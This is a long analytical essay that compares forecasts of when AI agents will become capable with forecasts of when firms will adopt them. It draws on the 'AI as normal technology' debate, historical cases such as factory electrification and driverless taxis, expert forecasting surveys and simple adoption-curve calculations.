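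The companies could also choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that he hoped the industry would do so. But a partial slowdown may achieve less than it seems to. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

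Even if AI research has accelerated as much as METR thinks, AI companies are very unusual adopters. Their staff build the agents, much of their work is code that a computer can test, and they control most of the systems that the agents use. They also don't pay the list price. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at customer prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. The median business on Ramp spends a tiny fraction of that.

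The usual reply is that other firms will come to use agents as AI companies do now. Coding agents have spread from AI companies to many other technology firms, and token prices are falling. AI companies are a reasonable guide to what software companies will do, because their work is similar, but a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank will do, where an error can hurt a patient or break the law and no quick test shows whether the agent was right.

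### Dates for capability and dates for adoption

Many of the shortest forecasts are about when AI will be able to do something, but readers often treat them as forecasts of when businesses will use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and think that confusing the three explains some of the disagreement about dates. AI can reach a major capability milestone without transforming society. OpenAI notes in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, a famous milestone for decades, daily life carried on much as before.

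*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of rapid change. In it, a leading company has AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027. Even in this scenario, the company doesn't release a smaller version to the public until July. Other firms then almost stop hiring programmers, but they still need human help to deploy AI, and the consultants who provide it do very well.

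In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding a few years later than their earlier model did. Naam notes that their recent updates still point to an AI takeoff fairly soon, and Mowshowitz puts the acceleration that METR measured several months ahead of the original scenario. Both comparisons concern AI research, so they don't test the scenario's predictions about jobs or businesses outside the AI industry.

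The heads of AI companies mostly forecast capability too. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, according to Digg. Legg means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, which is an easier target than Hassabis's. Neither forecast covers when firms will give such a system authority over money or contracts.

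Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has distinguished more clearly between capability and adoption. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he described a fast exponential in what models can do, followed by a second in their spread through the economy. He thought there was about an even chance that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. He expected it to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. All three have a commercial interest in persuading investors that powerful AI is close, although Amodei's proposal would also restrict Anthropic.

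The delay between capability and adoption matters as much for rule-making as the date of AGI. Suppose Hassabis's later date is right and capable systems arrive in 2029, and that the window for a liability statute closes once firms routinely let agents make commitments. Legislators who need three years for the statute could start as late as 2031 if firms take five years to reach that point, but would have to start by 2027 if firms take only one.

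## The case for slow adoption

The view that agents will take decades to change the economy doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. The best-known argument for it is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect large economic effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades", and they offer this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it.

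They divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal work: a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. A sudden invention does little to speed up the later stages, because each has its own limits.

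The stages also delay one another. Developers improve a product by watching how it fails in use, so the pace at which customers adopt it limits how fast developers can learn. DeepMind's program AlphaZero could master chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Developers of driverless cars used a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but it took them more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand the driving in each round.

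### What "normal" means

The word "normal" misled many readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean that its effects will be small or easy to predict. Some readers had also taken the thesis as a bet that AI would stop improving, and interest in it surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't welcome this support, because they expect slow effects even if capability rises fast. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about the thesis, and benchmark results are poor evidence against it. Testing it requires data on how people use AI and what effects that use has.

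Their position has shifted a little since then. The guide held that the thesis would survive even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improving AI as an example. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards such self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents. But METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes Narayanan's exception more important than it seemed in 2025.

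### Reliability over many steps

An agent's average accuracy is the share of tasks it gets right. Its reliability is how consistently it gets them right and how predictable its mistakes are. Suppose a firm has 10,000 invoices to pay each month and two agents that would each get 95% of them right. Agent A makes all 500 of its mistakes on invoices in foreign currencies, while agent B makes its mistakes at random. The firm can give those invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to A, but with B it has to check all 10,000 or accept the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the capability-reliability gap, and in February 2026 they published a paper with Stephan Rabanser on how to measure it.

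Long tasks make small error rates expensive. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Agents that notice and repair their mistakes can complete long tasks more reliably than their error rate per step suggests. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired mistake rises from 37% to 90%. Coding agents can often repair their mistakes because they can run tests. A purchasing agent that orders the wrong grade of steel may not find out until the steel is delivered.

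The formula also implies that an agent that succeeds at a task 50% of the time has to cut its error rate per step by a factor of about 69 to reach 99%, a rate that a cautious firm would accept. The factor is the same however many steps the task has, because the average number of fatal errors per task has to fall from 0.69 to 0.01. If error rates halved every time METR's time horizon doubled, agents would reach 99% in just under two years. Unreliability alone can therefore explain a delay of years, but probably not of decades.

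### Liability and safety rules

Safety can hold back adoption for much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. In most of these cases, organisations still relied on simple, decades-old statistical models.

One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

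Regulators enforce caution in medicine, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for other high-risk uses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the thesis show a forecast that radiology will grow for decades, though apparently not because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill.

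Liability has a similar effect even when a product doesn't need a regulator's approval. A firm that must pay for its agent's mistakes will want a person to check the work. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) that societies can choose to keep people accountable through laws and shared norms, however capable AI becomes.

This is the strongest mechanism in the case for slow adoption, because better AI doesn't remove it. But it slows adoption most where strict rules already exist. Nobody licenses shopping agents, and the law on who pays for their mistakes is unsettled. For agents in commerce, the case therefore relies partly on rules that legislators haven't written yet.

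### Knowledge that only staff have

Developers can't collect employees' unwritten knowledge from the internet, so agents have to learn it separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and fear of leaks limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

Even programmers have this problem, although most of their work is in writing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions between developers and coding agents. Developers most often asked for help understanding existing code (19% of requests, compared with 13% for generating new code), and only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes developers saved. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

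This barrier should shrink as employees work through agents, because more of what they know ends up in instructions and logs that agents can read. In the process, the firm also becomes more dependent on its agents, particularly if the employees later leave.

### Electrification and the redesign of work

The main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened.

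A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came once they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers got more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train differently.

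Waiting was often sensible because the old factories still worked, and tearing one down to save on power rarely paid. Electricity prices also didn't fall substantially until about 1914.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor. But part of the delay in electrification came from buildings and power lines, and firms can change software and job descriptions much faster. Electrification is therefore evidence that large gains require reorganisation, but weaker evidence that reorganisation takes 40 years.

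### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that redesigns its work around a new technology uses labour to develop new processes and train staff. This work is valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, roughly in the shape of a J.

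Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to rebuilding its purchasing around agents, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although all 100 did useful work. Two years later the new process is running, all 100 are back in production, and they make 120 units. Measured productivity is now a third higher than during the dip, partly because of an investment the statistics never recorded. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, with such investments in computer hardware and software counted, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

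Flat productivity could therefore mean either that AI does little for firms or that they are investing heavily and will soon benefit. Firms build agents into their work during the dip in the J-curve, so if regulators wait for AI to show up in productivity statistics, agents may already be entrenched.

### More code but few more releases

Programmers adopted agents early, so software is the best place to look for these bottlenecks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

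Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more software releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that having more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how tight this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* the amount of finished software, and set all three to 1 before AI. With equal weights, which are only for illustration,

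*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *X* rises to 2.8, as commits did, and *H* stays at 1, finished software increases by 24%. If *X* became infinite, finished software would increase by only 26%.

Customers were another bottleneck. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces. The data don't cover software that companies write for themselves, and they predate the best current agents.

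These results are much better evidence for slow economic effects than for slow adoption. Agents changed how programmers work within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has compressed the execution step while people still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. They report that American software employment is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than Federal Reserve economists think it would have without AI.

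Human review slows releases, but it is also the check on agents' work, so the delay is reassuring for governance only while firms keep reviewing. A firm can drop the review in a day. It has good reason not to, since in SWE-chat the code that developers accepted from agents with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on how many firms are taking that risk with important systems.

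### Driverless taxis and ordinary adopters

Driverless taxis show how adoption goes when a mistake can kill someone. In 2009, Google started the driverless car project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis a year later. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and passed half a million by November 2026.

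That month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, Fortune reported, though its cars kept running on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to driverless cars as a case where people hold back a technology already safer than what it replaces.

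The slow view fits the first 15 years of this history well, but growth since 2024 suggests adoption can speed up a lot once a product is reliable enough, even with interruptions. Most agents should also face fewer obstacles than taxis, since nobody has to build a fleet of them or get permission city by city.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, thinks people are adopting generative AI in an ordinary way too. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the published version of his remarks to a conference of historians, calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". People hear about a tool, watch early adopters, try it themselves and keep it if it helps. Hype gets more people to experiment, but in Vinsel's view they trust their own experience more than the hype. Most wait until a tool's usefulness is obvious.

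Vinsel gives no figures, and his main example is historians choosing research tools. The steady increase in AI use that the Census Bureau reports is consistent with his account. So is an older estimate, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. His account may fit agents less well, because once a software company switches on an agent inside a program that people already use, many of them will never separately decide to adopt it.

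### Could agents remove the bottlenecks?

Supporters of the rapid view expect agents to help install themselves. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and sees no reason why AI couldn't do any given thing a person can, including managing other AIs. A company that wanted to automate a task could pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next round of training, which would turn at least some unwritten knowledge into data.

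In the simplified model of software production, if agents also doubled the effective amount of review, so that *H* rose to 2 while *X* rose to 2.8, finished software would increase by 127% instead of 24%. Slow effects today therefore don't rule out a sudden acceleration once AI can do the work that currently limits output. Demirer and colleagues also expect the constraint to loosen if agents write code that needs less review or take over later stages.

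Whether better agents can remove a bottleneck depends on whether it comes from a lack of skill or a lack of permission. They can make up for a shortage of skilled reviewers, but they can't license themselves to practise medicine or take a human manager's place in court. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption is therefore stronger for permissions than for skills. But people can grant permissions quickly, and a firm that is losing customers to a faster competitor has a strong reason to do so.

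### New firms and early misuse

Slow firms may also matter less if new ones replace them. The history of electrification partly supports this argument. Growing industries were among the first to benefit because they were building new factories anyway and could design them around electric motors. A new accounting firm could likewise start with agents and hire people only where it needed them. Some investors are trying to move faster by buying existing accounting or dental practices and rebuilding them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to tell whether this will work.

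New firms usually grow slowly, though. In the United States, firms up to five years old employ only about a tenth of private-sector workers, although firms that run mostly on agents could win a larger share of sales than of jobs. New firms also need customers and sometimes licences, and the app marketplaces suggest that making something cheaper to produce doesn't automatically create demand for it. If new firms replace old ones, adoption in lightly regulated fields could plausibly take a decade rather than several, but there is little evidence yet that this has begun.

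Average adoption is the wrong measure for some dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, pointing out that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Unreliability doesn't protect anyone from them either. A criminal whose agent fails nine times in ten at opening fraudulent bank accounts can run it 1,000 times and get about 100 accounts.

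A few early adopters can also be enough to settle a technical standard before use becomes widespread. Even if AI agents affect the economy slowly, the window for protocol design could therefore close within a few years.

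## Forecasts of adoption and how to judge them

Anyone deciding when to start work on a rule needs numbers for adoption, but the best-known statements of the rapid and slow views include few. More precise forecasts exist, but the most careful ones cover AI in general, and many forecasts about agents come from firms that sell advice to companies thinking of buying agents.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

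The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who answer new questions every month. About 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public answer them too.

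In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American work hours in 2030. The experts also forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The public's median for 2030 was 10%, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* specifies how the answer will be settled, as more forecasting questions should. The result will come from a future round of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study that a panel of experts selects.

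The experts' forecasts look about right so far. The measured share rose from 4.1% in autumn 2024 to 6.3% in spring 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* That is slightly above a straight line between the experts' figures for 2025 and 2027. If the share keeps growing by about 28% a year, it will reach 18% in the second half of 2030. If it instead keeps adding 1.3 percentage points a year, it will be only about 12% at the end of 2030. The experts' forecast of 18% therefore depends on exponential growth continuing at its current rate.

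But this measure would miss much of an agent economy. An hour with a chatbot counts as much as an hour spent directing ten agents, and work an agent does alone adds nothing to the share.

In spring 2026 the panel raised its forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. A higher forecast of AI's impact by 2040 is weak evidence about how many work hours AI will assist in 2030.

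LEAP asked its experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger reports this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer 23%, expecting some colleagues to disagree.

### Economists' forecasts under three scenarios

LEAP's main forecasts don't show whether an expert who expects slow adoption doubts the technology or doubts that firms will use it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues designed a survey to find out (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and they paid the experts $100 an hour.

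Every respondent gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents were told to ignore adoption when choosing between scenarios, since regulation or social norms could delay the use of a capable system.

| Scenario for 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | Work hours that AI assists, 2030 |
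|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% |
| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% | 10.1% |

(The growth and work-hours figures are the economists' medians.)

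Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that even in a rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects it to assist in only about a quarter of work hours that year. The economists pointed to the long delays before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity, and to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. AI experts expected somewhat faster economic growth in the same scenario, at 3.7% a year by 2030 and 5.3% by 2050, compared with the economists' 3.3% and 3.5%.

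The economists' overall figure of 10.1% is also well below LEAP's 18%, although both surveys asked about work hours in 2030. Part of the gap may come from different starting points, since Karger and colleagues compare their forecast with an estimate of 3.35% for 2024, while LEAP's experts started from about 4.1%. The economists expected the share to triple, and LEAP's experts expected it to grow a little over fourfold.

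Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 121 made the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past values.

### What the experts disagree about

Two economists can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much growth the same AI would produce. Karger and colleagues separated these sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts by cause.

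About 79% of the spread in forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Another 5% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen. Disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for 0.3%.

The raw answers show why that last number is so small. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% raises an overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. When they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

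The calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the result. The economists' probabilities for the slow scenario varied widely (the middle half ran from 17% to 60%), but their growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 points apart, so that variation would account for a difference of roughly 0.26 points. Another problem, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two people may have imagined quite different AI when they read the same scenario.

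The result also depends on who answered. For someone who thinks very capable AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, the odds of getting such AI matter most. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts disagree mostly about the AI rather than the economics, which may well be true of a group that includes more people with this view.

However, Karger and colleagues have a second piece of evidence for their finding, from a shorter version of the survey that they gave to LEAP's panel in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but still forecast the same 2.5% growth to 2030. Convincing economists that AI will improve quickly may therefore do little to change their forecasts, and evidence about what firms do with capable AI should change them more.

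### Commercial forecasts of agents

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. A high cancellation rate doesn't by itself show that adoption will be slow, because adoption also depends on how many projects companies start. If companies start 10,000 projects and cancel 60%, 4,000 survive, compared with 600 if they start 1,000 and cancel 40%. In the same announcement, Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by themselves by 2028, up from none in 2024, which suggests fast adoption.

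Gartner's announcement gave no calculation behind the 40%. It cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organisations were investing in agents, which is a poor guide to cancellations. Gartner sells advice to companies that choose technology, and both the warning and the promise give those companies a reason to buy it.

McKinsey estimated in October 2025 that agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of American consumer retail revenue by 2030. Agents' orders through Stripe over the Black Friday weekend of 2026 were equivalent to about $1.8 billion a year. To reach $1 trillion in 2030 from that level, agents' purchases would have to grow almost fivefold every year for four years. If agents buy five times as much as Stripe records, their purchases would have to grow a little over threefold a year. That is fast but not absurd, since Anthropic's revenue grew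 twelvefold in a year.

The bigger problem is that McKinsey counts sales that agents "orchestrate", which could include a customer buying a sofa that an agent recommended. The forecast could therefore come true even if agents had almost no authority to spend money. The estimate is also "up to" $1 trillion, so a result of $50 billion wouldn't contradict it. McKinsey advises retailers on preparing for agents, so it benefits if they find the figure alarming.

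Other commercial forecasts are hard to check for different reasons. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* announces a forecast of AI's effect on American jobs to 2030, but only clients can read the full version. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* forecasts that AI will add a few tenths of a percentage point to American growth over the coming year. The claim is modest and has a short deadline, but nobody can observe how much the economy would have grown without AI.

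### S-curves and the Bass model

Forecasters who use a formula usually assume that adoption follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The simplest version is the logistic curve. Let *A* be the share of firms that have adopted a technology, *K* the highest share that ever will (the ceiling) and *r* the growth rate. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

Adoption speeds up as more firms adopt and slows down as fewer remain. The solution is

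*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *m* is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest.

The logistic curve can't explain how the first firm came to adopt, because with *A* at zero nothing ever happens. The marketing scholar Frank Bass fixed this in 1969. In the Bass model, *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

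Here *p* is the rate at which people adopt without influence from other adopters, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate others. New adoptions peak after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years. A review of past applications found averages of about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*, which put the peak a little over six years after launch.

Agents that arrive inside programs people already use could spread much faster, because their *p* is higher. With *p* at 0.10 and the same *q*, new adoptions peak in under three years. But the Bass model describes only first adoption, so it counts a firm that tries an agent once the same as a firm that can't work without one.

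The levelling off also affects economic forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's boost to productivity growth will peak in 2032, because adoption eventually saturates. Karger and colleagues cite its estimate that AI will raise GDP by just 1.5% by 2035.

### Extending the Census figures

The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of employers found that 17.3% of firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Both figures come from the same version of the question, so we can fit a logistic curve to them. Rearranging the formula gives

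ln(*A*/(*K* − *A*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*)

The left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, which makes it easy to extend.

Suppose first that every firm will eventually use AI, so *K* is 100%:

1. In November 2025 the left-hand side was ln(17.3/82.7) = −1.565.
2. In October 2026 it was ln(24.6/75.4) = −1.120.
3. It rose by 0.445 in 46 weeks, or 0.88 years, so *r* is about 0.50 a year.
4. When half of firms use AI, it will be ln(50/50) = 0. It has 1.120 left to rise, which takes about 2.2 years. Half of firms will therefore use AI around the end of 2028.

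Suppose that 40% of firms never find a use for AI, so *K* is 60%. The two values become ln(17.3/42.7) = −0.903 and ln(24.6/35.4) = −0.364, and *r* is about 0.61. Adoption by 50% of all firms is then close to the ceiling, and its value is ln(50/10) = 1.609. Reaching that level takes (1.609 + 0.364)/0.61, or about 3.2 years, which gives a date of the end of 2029.

| Assumption | Half of firms use AI | Forecast for end of 2027 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
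|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, ceiling 100% | December 2028 | 38% | 50% |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 60% | December 2029 | 36% | 44% |
| Straight line | October 2029 | 35% | 43% |

A curve with any ceiling can fit two data points perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which of these is right. Another year of data won't help much, because the two logistic curves will be only two percentage points apart at the end of 2027, and the survey has moved by 1.4 points in a single fortnight. If the October figure is wrong by one point, the date in the first row moves by four or five months. A ceiling below 50% would mean that more than half of firms never use AI.

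All these dates are for the use of AI in general, not agents specifically. There is no comparable series for agents yet. Agents might spread slowly among firms that already use AI, or very quickly once a product becomes reliable.

If we count people instead of firms, the halfway point has already passed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### How earlier forecasts turned out

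The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares their answers with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their expectations. TechInformed reported that in the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

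The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that firms' expectations were, on average, within two percentage points of actual use. This is less impressive given how few firms used AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption rose by 3.9 points in the year before the Census Bureau changed its question, so a forecast of no change over six months of that year would also have missed by about two points. The forecast at the end of 2025 was better than a forecast of no change, since actual use rose by about three points.

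Firms have a shorter record of forecasting AI's effects on their business. The executives in *Firm Data on AI*, most of whom had seen no effect so far, expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Researchers can check these forecasts around the start of 2029.

Experts have done much worse at forecasting capability, mostly because they underestimated how fast it would improve. In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP's participants forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's time-horizon test. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview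 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts could have made a better forecast by extrapolating the existing trend. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR had already published a doubling time of 4.3 months for its 50% horizon, and at that rate the record 80% horizon would have reached almost six hours.

The panel made the same mistake elsewhere. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. Experts also gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical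 problem by 2030, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. He includes his own forecasts, which also underestimated progress.

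LEAP's experts badly underestimated capability in 2026, but their forecast for work hours is almost on track, so forecasts of adoption are not necessarily too slow by the same amount. If capability quickly drove adoption, work hours should also have exceeded the forecast. So far they haven't, which is some evidence for the slow view. But the latest figure for work hours is from spring 2026, and many of the best agents came out after that.

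### A procedure for judging a forecast

Sarma and colleagues point out that few AI forecasts have reached their deadlines, so nobody has a long record to judge forecasters by. Some checks work without one:

1. Identify which of the six thresholds, from capability to dependence, the forecast is about.
2. Read the exact question and find the unit. Firms, workers, work hours and dollars all give different curves.
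3. Find out who will decide whether the forecast came true, when, and from what data.
4. Compare it with two simple alternatives, no change and a continued trend. A forecast that differs from both needs a reason.
5. Look up the forecaster's record on similar questions, and what they sell.
6. Check whether the forecast assumes that governments and companies do nothing. A forecast of unregulated adoption can't tell a regulator what a rule would change.

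The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date by which machines could outperform people at lower cost was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The 69-year gap therefore seems to come mostly from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

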